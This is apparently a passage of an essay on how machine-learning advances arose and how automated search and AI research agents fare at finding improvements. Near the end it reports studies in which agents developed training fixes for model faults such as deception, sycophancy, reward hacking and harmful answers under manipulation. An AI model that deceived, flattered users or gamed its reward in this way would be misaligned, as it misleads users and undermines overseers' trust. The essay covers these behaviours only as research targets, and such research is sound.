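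Computing U and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had shown that an earlier optimizer, Shampoo, makes this adjustment when its running averages are switched off. They also pointed to a fast approximation that uses only matrix multiplication. Jordan and his collaborators then tuned the approximation's coefficients for speed and found that the strengths could be off by about 30% without harming training, which no one had derived in advance.

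The optimizer Muon was tested in public speed competitions. In one, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips, and Muon made the record run about 1.35 times faster. In another, it cut the time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy from 3.3 seconds to 2.6. Jordan argued that researchers keep announcing better optimizers because they compare new ones with badly tuned old ones. In a competition, the holders of the old record have a strong incentive to tune theirs well.

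The gain at large scale took longer to establish. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a roughly 2-fold gain after two modifications, and then used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters. In a separate comparison with carefully tuned rivals, the best optimizers of this kind were 1.4 times faster for small models but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon is clearly useful, but the size of its advantage depends on what it is compared with.

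### Reasoning by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. The basic algorithm for neural networks dates from 1992. By 2022, researchers had applied a simple form of reinforcement learning to reasoning. In a method called STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the attempts that end in a correct answer.

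OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and showed that it performed better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The company gave almost no details, so outsiders can't say how many experiments it took. DeepSeek published far more about its R1 model in January 2025. Its researchers gave a large base model problems in mathematics and programming and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check. The model's success rate on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% without any human examples of good reasoning.

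The same approach had failed on DeepSeek's smaller models, which had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive but not much better. DeepSeek also reported giving up on two methods that were more elaborate, one that rewarded each step of the reasoning and one that searched through a tree of possible steps. The company estimated that the final reinforcement learning cost about $294,000, compared with more than $5 million for the base model. Neither figure includes the failed experiments.

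A model that almost never solves a problem earns almost no rewards to learn from. Better base models removed that obstacle. Other groups have since got the method to work on much smaller models, using easier puzzles or base models with a lot of mathematics in their training data, so there is no single size threshold. But a researcher who had tried the method on the models of 2019 would reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

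### Could a blind search have found them?

A blind search changes things and measures the results without any theory of what should help. How well it would do at finding an idea depends on how much the idea differs from existing methods and how many resources each test takes. It matters less whether the idea was originally discovered by reasoning, since a search might find it another way.

| Advance | Distance from earlier methods | How people found it | Cost of checking it |
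|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Far from recurrent networks, close to other designs of 2016–17 | Reasoning, then many variants | Low for translation |
| Chinchilla | Very close | A grid of measurements | Very high |
| Gated activations | Very close | Trying combinations | Low |
| Batch normalization | Moderate | Reasoning from a disputed theory | Low |
| Muon | Moderate | Mathematics, then tuning | Low for small models |
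| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Close, since the method was old | Retrying it on stronger models | High, because it needs a strong base model |

Gated activations are the easiest case for automated search. Once someone has the idea of a gate and a list of activation functions, a short program can try every combination. A machine search called Primer, summarised on Google Research's *Noam Shazeer* page, later got most of its gains from two similarly simple changes, one of which squares the output of ReLU. Chinchilla is also easy to specify, because only two numbers vary, but its largest groups of comparison runs used 3 × 10^21 FLOP per model, as much compute as 2,500 of the small tests from the rescaling example.

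Trial-and-error search might well have found batch normalization, which is made of simple arithmetic and more than halves the training steps on its own. Muon would have been harder to find. Testing an optimizer takes only minutes, but few random formulas make useful ones, and Jordan's team used mathematics to identify which coefficients were worth tuning. To find the advances in reasoning, a search would have had to retry old failures each time the base models improved, and each retry took a lot of compute.

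The transformer is the hard case, and a large search took place just before it appeared. In March 2017 Denny Britz and colleagues at Google published the results of several hundred training runs on the same English-to-German translation task, which together used more than 250,000 chip-hours. They varied the size, depth and attention mechanism of recurrent networks and found better settings for them. A base transformer takes 96 chip-hours to train. Even if the older chips in the search ran at less than a third of the speed, the same number of chip-hours would have been enough to train more than 700 base transformers. Britz and colleagues were trying to tune the existing design, not replace it, but their work shows how much computation a search can use without leaving the framework it starts in.

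Suppose that getting from a recurrent network to the transformer takes five changes that help only in combination. A list of twenty candidate changes that includes the right five contains 15,504 possible combinations of five. Testing them all at the size of the base model would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 4% of the large training run in the rescaling example. A list of a thousand candidates contains 8 trillion combinations, and testing them all would take as much computation as 20 million large runs. On these assumptions, testing every combination is feasible only after someone has narrowed the list.

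A search doesn't have to make all five changes at once, however, if the designs in between also score well, and some of them did. ConvS2S, a translation system that Facebook researchers published a month before the transformer, had already replaced recurrence with convolution, kept attention, and added information about word positions. It scored 25.16, between two recurrent systems from Google (24.6 and 26.03), and took less than half as much computing power to train as either. Replacing its convolutions with self-attention (attention among the words of a single sentence) is a fairly small change from there.

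*you could have invented transformers*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, derives the transformer's whole design through a chain of small changes. It describes the step from dynamic convolutions to self-attention as the trickiest, and not obvious. Dynamic convolutions, whose filters change with the input, were only published in 2019, so the field didn't yet have that idea when the transformer came out in 2017. A search that kept many partly successful designs alive could perhaps have found the transformer, but nobody can confidently estimate how much searching that would have taken.

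### What the published record hides

Papers usually describe a shorter route than the one their authors took. Vaswani and colleagues reported 18 variants out of what their footnote calls "countless" ones. Their paper omits Jones's story about removing parts of the model and presents the lack of recurrence as following from arguments about speed and distance. Both accounts can be true, since Uszkoreit had a reason for wanting to drop recurrence and the team still had to discover that this was possible. A reader who sees only the arguments will overestimate the role of reasoning. Ioffe and Szegedy's paper likewise moves from a theory to a method, and outsiders can't tell how many other normalization schemes the two researchers tried first.

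Famous cases are also a biased sample because they succeeded. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published a paper on capsule networks, a new framework for vision based on a careful argument about how objects relate to their parts. The framework attracted enormous interest, but few people use it today. If it had succeeded, it would appear in histories like this one as proof of the value of insight. Failed searches are even less visible, because hardly anyone publishes a list of small changes that didn't help.

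*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) re-tested many published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. GEGLU did help, with a final loss of 1.807 against 1.865 for the ordinary transformer. But Shazeer, who proposed GEGLU, was one of the researchers, and the codebase was the one he had used originally, so the test was not fully independent.

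SELU, an activation function whose inventors supported it with a mathematical appendix of about ninety pages, did much worse than ReLU, at 1.967. It was designed for simpler networks, so the result doesn't refute the proofs. Even so, SELU didn't transfer to this setting despite its careful derivation, while the unexplained method did. The success rate is low even among ideas that looked good enough to publish, and it must be lower still among all the ideas people tried.

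Choosing famous cases also favours large changes. Small adjustments to a data filter rarely get a written history, even if a hundred of them together matter more than Muon. Six discovery stories can show how particular advances came about, but not what share of progress came from each route.

### Did the ideas depend on rare minds?

If several people reach the same idea independently at about the same time, the field probably didn't need any one of them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in science and technology, including calculus and the telephone. There are many in AI too. Within two months of the paper by Bahdanau and colleagues, groups at DeepMind and Facebook published systems that used similar weighted look-ups to read from a memory. Alex Graves had used a related mechanism to generate handwriting a year earlier, and Turing Post reports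 that Jürgen Schmidhuber claims priority for a 1992 paper. Several groups were also trying to eliminate recurrence in 2016 and 2017. Vaswani and colleagues name three other systems built for that purpose, all based on convolution.

Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model with much the same recipe as DeepSeek-R1, on the same day that R1 came out. Both companies found that they could do without the more elaborate methods. Their similarity is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because o1 had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning, and knowing that something works makes it far easier to find, even with no details.

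A simple model can be used to estimate from such coincidences how often a reachable idea is missed. Suppose that independent groups find a reachable idea at random, and that on average m groups find it while it would still be new. The share of found ideas with only one discoverer is then m / (e^m − 1). If half of all discoveries had more than one discoverer, m would be about 1.26, and the chance that nobody finds a given idea in that time would be e^(−1.26), or 28%. With twice as many groups, this would fall to 8%. Losing one team would usually cause a delay, and adding teams would produce some ideas that the field would otherwise have missed, though with diminishing returns.

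Research groups aren't independent of each other, since they read the same papers and often hire the same people. Their members are also highly trained and chosen partly for their judgement. Because several groups had the same idea, we know no single one was indispensable, but we can't conclude that a hundred thousand competent, unoriginal researchers would have had it too.

Having the idea may not be the hard part. In 2015, David Carlson and colleagues proposed making a training step equally large in every direction, and another group tried something similar in 2022, but neither version caught on. Researchers adopted the idea only after Jordan's team had a fast way to compute it and a public contest where they could show that it worked.

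## What did automated search find before research agents?

Automated search tests trial and error more directly than stories of discovery do, because a program generates the candidates and researchers can count them. As early as 1994, Samy Bengio and colleagues used simulated evolution to look for a learning rule for a network of four neurons. Very large searches began around 2016, years before AI agents could run whole experiments by themselves.

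### How neural architecture search works

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's design. It needs a space of possible designs, a way to propose candidates, a short training run to test each one, and a rule for using the scores to choose what to try next.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each design was a stack of convolutional layers and specified, for each layer, the filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the filter width (the same four values) and the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). That gives 64 options per layer and about 10^27 possible networks with 15 layers, before counting the possible connections that skip layers.

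A small recurrent network, called the controller, proposed the designs by picking one number after another. Each proposed network then trained for 50 passes through the data, and its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images became its score. Reinforcement learning used the scores to adjust the controller's parameters in the direction

(1/m) · Σ_k Σ_t ∇ log P(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1)) · (R_k − b)

where m is the number of networks in a batch, a_t is the t-th choice in the design of network k, R_k is that network's score, and b is a running average of earlier scores. This makes the choices behind above-average networks more likely and the choices behind poor ones less likely.

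The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 chips. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives its duration as two weeks, but the 2019 survey *AutoML* gives 28 days. Even at two weeks, the search would have used about 270,000 chip-hours, slightly more than Britz and colleagues used to tune recurrent translation networks.

The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, after the researchers widened every layer by hand. DenseNet, a comparable network designed by people, had an error rate of 3.74%, and its best version had 3.46%. The search started from an untrained controller and roughly equalled the best human designs.

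Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word. The cell they found reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a small language benchmark, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Other researchers soon reached 57.3 with an ordinary LSTM, a design from 1997, by training it with better safeguards against memorising the data.

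### Random search catches up

Later systems tested candidates with much less computation. In ENAS, all the candidates share a single set of parameters, so the program doesn't have to train each one from scratch. According to *AutoML*, ENAS needed about ten hours on one chip. Another system, DARTS, blends the options and gradually shifts weight towards the better ones.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much the clever proposal procedures contributed. They used the same search space as DARTS but picked designs at random. For the language benchmark, each cell has eight steps, and each step applies one of four functions to the original input or the output of an earlier step, which allows about 2.6 billion cells. They trained random cells briefly and gave more training only to the best quarter in each round.

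With the same computing budget as DARTS, random search tested just over 300 cells. The best had a perplexity of 56.4, against published results of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. Random search with shared parameters reached 55.5, although a second run gave 56.5. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 2.85% error, close to the 2.76% reported for DARTS. Earlier comparisons had made random search look much weaker because they tried as few as one random design.

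If we draw n designs at random from a space, the chance that at least one is in the best fraction p is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 draws, the chance of getting one from the best 1% is 95%. If sophisticated methods do little better than random sampling, good designs must be common in the space. They were common because the people who designed these spaces had already chosen convolutions, useful activation functions and sensible ways to connect layers. Much of the insight was therefore in place before the search began.

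This result has limits. Li and Talwalkar did not test the original system of Zoph and Le, who had reported that its controller beat random search. The scores were also noisy enough to hide a modest advantage. Four repeat runs of DARTS each produced a winning design, and the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest error after 600. None of twelve recent papers on architecture search at major conferences came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

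### Evolving an algorithm from basic arithmetic

One way to test how much search depends on people's building blocks is to remove them. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) did this by searching a space built from 65 basic mathematical operations, mostly the kind people learn by the end of high school. Each candidate was a complete program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from errors. All the programs started out empty.

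The search used evolution, repeatedly taking a small random sample of programs, copying the best one with a random change, such as an added instruction, and discarding the oldest program in the population. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship and the search was limited to the necessary operations, only about one random program in 10 million was acceptable. The 300 random draws that were enough for Li and Talwalkar would have had a 0.003% chance of including one. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

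In one experiment by Real and colleagues, an evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard calculation of how each parameter affects the error. The researchers made this easier by supplying only the operations such a network needs and by generating the data with a similar network. They used 10,000 processor cores for a less restricted search on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. At the speeds they report, five days of such a search would test roughly ten to forty trillion programs.

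The best program told two classes apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by people. It had evolved several techniques that researchers had invented separately, including averaging its parameters over the course of training. Other searches produced techniques suited to the problem. When Real and colleagues allowed only a little training time, all 30 runs evolved programs that made smaller adjustments as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 runs when they allowed ten times as much.

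These are real discoveries made from very little, but researchers already knew all of them. Zoph and Le's network misclassified less than 4% of images when choosing among all ten classes, while the evolved program misclassified about 16% when choosing between two. The difference roughly measures how much the human-designed building blocks helped. AutoML-Zero's search space could not express convolution or batch normalization, partly because its programs handled one example at a time. AutoML-Zero was a demonstration, and practitioners did not adopt the evolved program.

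### Starting from the transformer

Researchers who wanted a useful result started their searches from a good design. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolution to search a space of about 7 × 10^115 designs, testing candidates on English-to-German translation. To save computing power, only candidates that beat the population's average received more training.

They also compared starting points. Searches that began with the transformer found networks with an average perplexity of 4.50, better than the transformer's own 4.75. Searches with the same budget that began with random designs tested 6,000 candidates each and ended at 5.23, worse than the transformer.

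The main search tested 15,000 candidates and used about as many training steps as 3,300 full training runs of the transformer. The winner combined attention with convolutions. So (2019) points out in *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* that the two halves of the network evolved separately and both acquired the same branching pair of convolutions, which suggests the pattern was not just luck.

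The Evolved Transformer beat the ordinary transformer by 0.7 points on the usual translation score at 7 million parameters, but by only 0.2 points at over 200 million. Its record score of 29.8 was 0.1 points higher than that of dynamic convolutions, a hand-designed architecture. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the original search at up to $150,000, and describes a $1,250 search whose design did slightly better in three of four runs. Google used the Evolved Transformer in its chatbot Meena in 2020, but the design never became standard, and Meena's successor, LaMDA, went back to a more ordinary transformer with gated activations.

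*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) worked with smaller parts. It described a transformer as a program made of operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, and edited that program by evolutionary search. Of the random programs generated at the same length as the transformer's, 78% were too unstable to train for more than five minutes, so the search again had to start from the transformer. It tested about 25,000 candidates, using an average of 1.1 chip-hours on each.

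The winning program contained many changes, and people had to work out which ones mattered. One change multiplied some of the network's signals by −1.12, which had no effect. Another usually made results worse, and a third helped small models much more than large ones. Ablations in two codebases showed that only two changes reliably helped: the squared ReLU, and a small convolution after each query, key and value, which mixes each word's numbers with those of the two words before it.

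Primer's headline gain was 4.2-fold at about 500 million parameters, but that was over an old version of the transformer. The old version took 15,700 chip-hours to train. A version with published refinements such as SwiGLU reached the same quality in 4,600, and Primer did so in 3,800. At that quality, Primer was only about 1.2 times as efficient as the best available human design. With longer training, to a higher quality, its advantage over that design rose to 2-fold. Primer's inventors warn that people can "game" such figures by training the comparison model for longer than is sensible. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computing power, the gain stayed roughly constant as that amount grew.

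Primer as a whole did not replace the transformer, but NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models and Karpathy's nanochat use one of its two main parts, squared ReLU. Most other large language models still use Shazeer's SwiGLU.

### An optimizer from a search

The Lion optimizer came from a similar search over short programs, starting from a version of Adam, the most widely used optimizer. For each parameter, Lion keeps a running average m of past gradients, which say how the loss responds to that parameter. Given a new gradient g, it computes

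u = sign(β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g)

and moves the parameter a fixed distance in the direction opposite to u. It then updates m in the same way, with a different constant β₂. Because the formula keeps only the sign, every parameter moves by the same amount. Adam stores two running averages per parameter, so Lion also saves memory.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, reported reducing training compute by up to 5-fold for an image classifier and up to 2.3-fold for image generators. For language models, they claimed only that performance was similar to or better than Adam's. They also found cases where the improvement was small or not statistically significant.

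Lion is the clearest case of practical use among these four searches, because Google adopted it in the system that predicts clicks on search ads. But it has not replaced variants of Adam in language-model training. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) argues that an optimizer found on small tasks will transfer to a large language model only if those tasks resemble language-model training closely enough.

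### Letting a language model propose the changes

Random edits usually break a program, but a language model trained on human code can propose edits that run and often make sense. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, used such a model to search for programs that solve mathematical problems. One problem was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three values along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496.

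AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extended the method to longer programs and more kinds of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that AlphaEvolve preserves variety, for instance by letting separate populations evolve in parallel, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other programs.

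Google reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one important operation in training Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which shortened the overall training time by 1%. These are Google's own figures, and outsiders can't check them. The savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small contributions to AI progress. About eighteen separate 1% savings would equal the 1.2-fold gain in the rescaling example.

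The best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Applied repeatedly to large matrices, the new method would reduce the number of multiplications from about n^2.807 to n^2.792, where n is the width of the matrix. Other methods have lower exponents in theory, so the result matters more as a discovery than for the multiplications it saves. Anyone can verify it by multiplying out the formulas. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues soon derived a version that needs no complex numbers.

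Other groups have reproduced at least part of this performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Under equal budgets, it also beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. These results are good evidence that the method works outside Google, but they don't bear on the savings in Google's data centres. Later groups also had an advantage over AlphaEvolve's developers because they already knew which scores were attainable.

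### Who defines the space?

A language model can in principle write any program, so AlphaEvolve has no fixed list of parts like the one Zoph and Le gave their controller. Some of the human contribution probably now comes through the model's training data, which makes the model more likely to produce techniques that programmers already use. People still supply the rest, as in the encryption project, where a programmer wrote the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

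Writing these can be hard research in itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often could not specify the problem properly until they had seen early results. Some newer systems automate the search procedure instead. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several successors, including EvoX, a "meta-evolution" system in which the search procedure itself can evolve, though someone or something must still decide what counts as success.

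Zoph and Le's language experiment shows how much the choice of search space can matter. They published it in November 2016, seven months before the transformer paper, and worked at the same company as most of the transformer's inventors. Their space held about 6 × 10^16 recurrent cells, and the search could test up to 15,000 of them. Every design in the space was recurrent, so even testing all of them would not have found a transformer. Yet Zoph and Le had already used a form of attention inside the controller, to choose which layers of an image network to connect.

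A language model that edits the whole program could delete the recurrence. But today's models have all learned about the transformer from their training data, so repeating the 2016 search with one of them would not show whether it could find that step without that knowledge.

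## What do AI agents find when success has a clear score?

In a search like AlphaEvolve, the language model only rewrites programs. An agent can also choose the next experiment, read the training logs, fix its own bugs and return to an idea that failed earlier. In six experiments between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers gave agents a score to improve and left them to work for two days to a month. The agents beat their starting point in all six, but some starting points were much harder to beat than others.

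### Training a small model faster

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave an agent control of nanochat, his program for training a small model to match GPT-2. He had spent months tuning it by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He called the setup autoresearch. In the public version, which the website Garry's List describes, a person only writes the instructions. The agent edits one file of training code, trains a model for exactly five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

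Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, or just under 3%. The agent tested them on a 12-layer model, and the improvements carried over to a 24-layer one, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Together, the 20 changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a 1.12-fold gain. The average gain per change was therefore about 0.6%, and the combined gain was smaller than that of the single 1.2-fold change in the rescaling example.

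At the end of January, Karpathy put the time at 3.04 hours in a post quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026). So the time had already fallen by a third in the weeks before the agent's result. Still, in two days an unattended agent found savings that a leading expert had missed.

An 11% saving is hard to judge without knowing what people could have done with the same program. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran its agents in one of Keller Jordan's public competitions, where people had already set records. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They may change the optimizer, the starting values and various settings, but not the network's design or the data. Running time doesn't count, so a record may use more computing power per step.

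In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached 2,930 training steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Both agents could read rival submissions, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

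In August 2026, Prime Intellect published a much broader comparison, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covered 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. Each agent had a machine with eight chips and a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and knew that a better recipe existed. The best human claim, still awaiting acceptance, was 2,600 steps.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, which closed 82% of the gap. It made half of that progress on the first day. The next best models, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, closed just over half, and the weakest model to improve on the recipe closed 7%.

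The scores are noisy. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs. *The Life of a Negative Result*, an essay about these experiments, points out that 16 of the 18 gaps between neighbouring entries are no larger than the typical difference between runs. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps is one of the two larger gaps.

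Almost all the models found the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how well they tested them. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful change because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models repeated borderline tests from several random starting points and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements would miss such pairs.

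On *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 scored tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, agents that kept their experience from earlier attempts also did better than agents that repeatedly started from scratch. A hundred thousand agents that never shared results would therefore waste much of their effort.

Other tests with the same small model have been less favourable to agents. In one by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes comparing agents with people by cost. It calls the budget at which people become more cost-effective the "expenditure horizon". METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the version of the competition that counts training time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents would have to beat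 that price near the record, where improvements are hardest to find.

### A measured hit rate

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) counted their failures, which researchers rarely do. They gave their agent system three problems, each with a recent published method to beat: identifying which member of a team of AI agents had caused a failure, making a language model produce text faster, and telling AI-written text from human writing. The system ran for about a month and used more than 20,000 chip-hours.

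It could not afford to test every idea, so a language model first scored each one from 0 to 100 for usefulness (v_u), quality (v_q) and exploration value (v_e), which is higher for ideas in unfamiliar territory. The system then tested the idea with the highest value of

w_u · v_u + w_q · v_q + κ · v_e

where w_u, w_q and κ are constants. Raising κ makes the system more adventurous.

| Problem | Ideas generated | Ideas tested | Improvements | Hit rate |
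|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent at fault | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Producing text faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

DeepScientist took about 950 chip-hours to find each improvement. Its hit rate was ten times higher on one problem than on another, probably because some fields had more room for improvement. In identifying which agent was at fault, it raised accuracy from the published method's 12% to 29% on one set of cases, and from 17% to 47% on another. In text generation, which engineers have already optimised heavily, the gain was 1.9%.

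Experts examined 300 of the failed tests and found that about 60% had stopped early because of errors in the code. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 460 ideas got a fair test, and 4.6% of those succeeded. Better programming alone could then more than double the success rate, provided the ideas stopped by bugs were as good as the others.

Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each problem, found a success rate of effectively zero, and concluded that filtering is essential. Their evidence is strong for only one of the three problems, finding the agent at fault. Even if the filter did nothing, 100 tests at the hit rates in the table would produce no improvement 31% of the time for text detection and 53% of the time for text generation, but only 0.2% of the time for finding the agent at fault.

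In a separate one-week trial, the system found one improvement with 4 chips, four with 8 and eleven with 16. The parallel searches shared their findings, which may explain why improvements grew faster than the number of chips, but with counts this small, the difference could also be luck.

### Agents against human researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its problems is how people could train a system that is better than they are at the task in question. Researchers study this by letting a weak model stand in for the people. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels, and the researchers measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

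PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Anthropic announced the study in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

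The human baseline was fairly weak. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 110 hours, and these two were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The comparison shows that agents can make fast progress on a problem like this, but we can't tell from it what two good researchers could have invented with $18,000 and the same tools.

The agents did better when each started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and they improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. The directions worked best when they were vague. In preliminary tests, agents did much worse when given a list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, and a fixed sequence of research steps also hurt their performance.

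Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The best one worked for checking both mathematics and computer code. The other worked for mathematics but failed for code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code. They also tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This is weak evidence about the other methods, because it was one attempt with a method that wasn't the best, and the researchers suspect they drew out the model's own judgements badly.

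Transfer was better in a larger study that August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving harmful answers when tricked. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training method they proposed got half an hour on one chip.

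Three to five tests measured each fault. On each test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, multiplying the n scores and taking the nth root, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one test unimproved. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

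The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success). For all ten faults, the top method also helped on a test that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised a single test did not find a method that generalised. In an early trial on a far larger system, an agent retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored close to the released one, though only on these ten faults.

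For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best of their 30 ideas on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For deception, Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the paper's chart shows 82% for the agents.

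Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw results they could use to revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who saw such a result would normally change something and try again. The fairest reading is that the agents did better by testing many attempts than people did with first ideas they couldn't test.

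Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human directions made no difference, although assigned directions had helped in the April study. The later agents had all read a survey of published methods first, which may have given them enough variety. Because of the survey, the agents without a human direction were still using human ideas.

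### Were the winning changes new?

Critics of autoresearch said that Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, the family of methods that includes neural architecture search. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and can use the internet. The agent did have those abilities, but The Decoder describes its findings as fine adjustments that interact in ways people easily miss, and a conventional search over settings might have found many of them. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code from Jordan's competition. It brought over two changes to the network's design that people had already invented, and the training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

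Prime Intellect writes, "None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method". The winning recipes combined known kinds of change, such as limits on the size of each adjustment, schedules that kept the adjustments large for longer, and averaging of the parameters near the end of training. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check in the earlier experiment, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company can't tell whether the competition or the models' ability explains the lack of new methods. The rules permit little beyond changes to the optimizer, and people have been searching that small area for a long time, so there may not be much left to invent there.

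DeepScientist's best methods look more original. Its top text detectors treat a passage as a signal and locate suspicious stretches with wavelets, a tool for finding local changes in sound and images. Its method for identifying which agent caused a failure checks whether a proposed correction would have prevented it. Three reviewers recruited by Weng and colleagues praised the novelty of the core ideas and rated the papers 5.00 on average, close to the 5.08 average for submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Wavelets are decades old, so applying them to text detection is still recombination, though it draws on a distant field.

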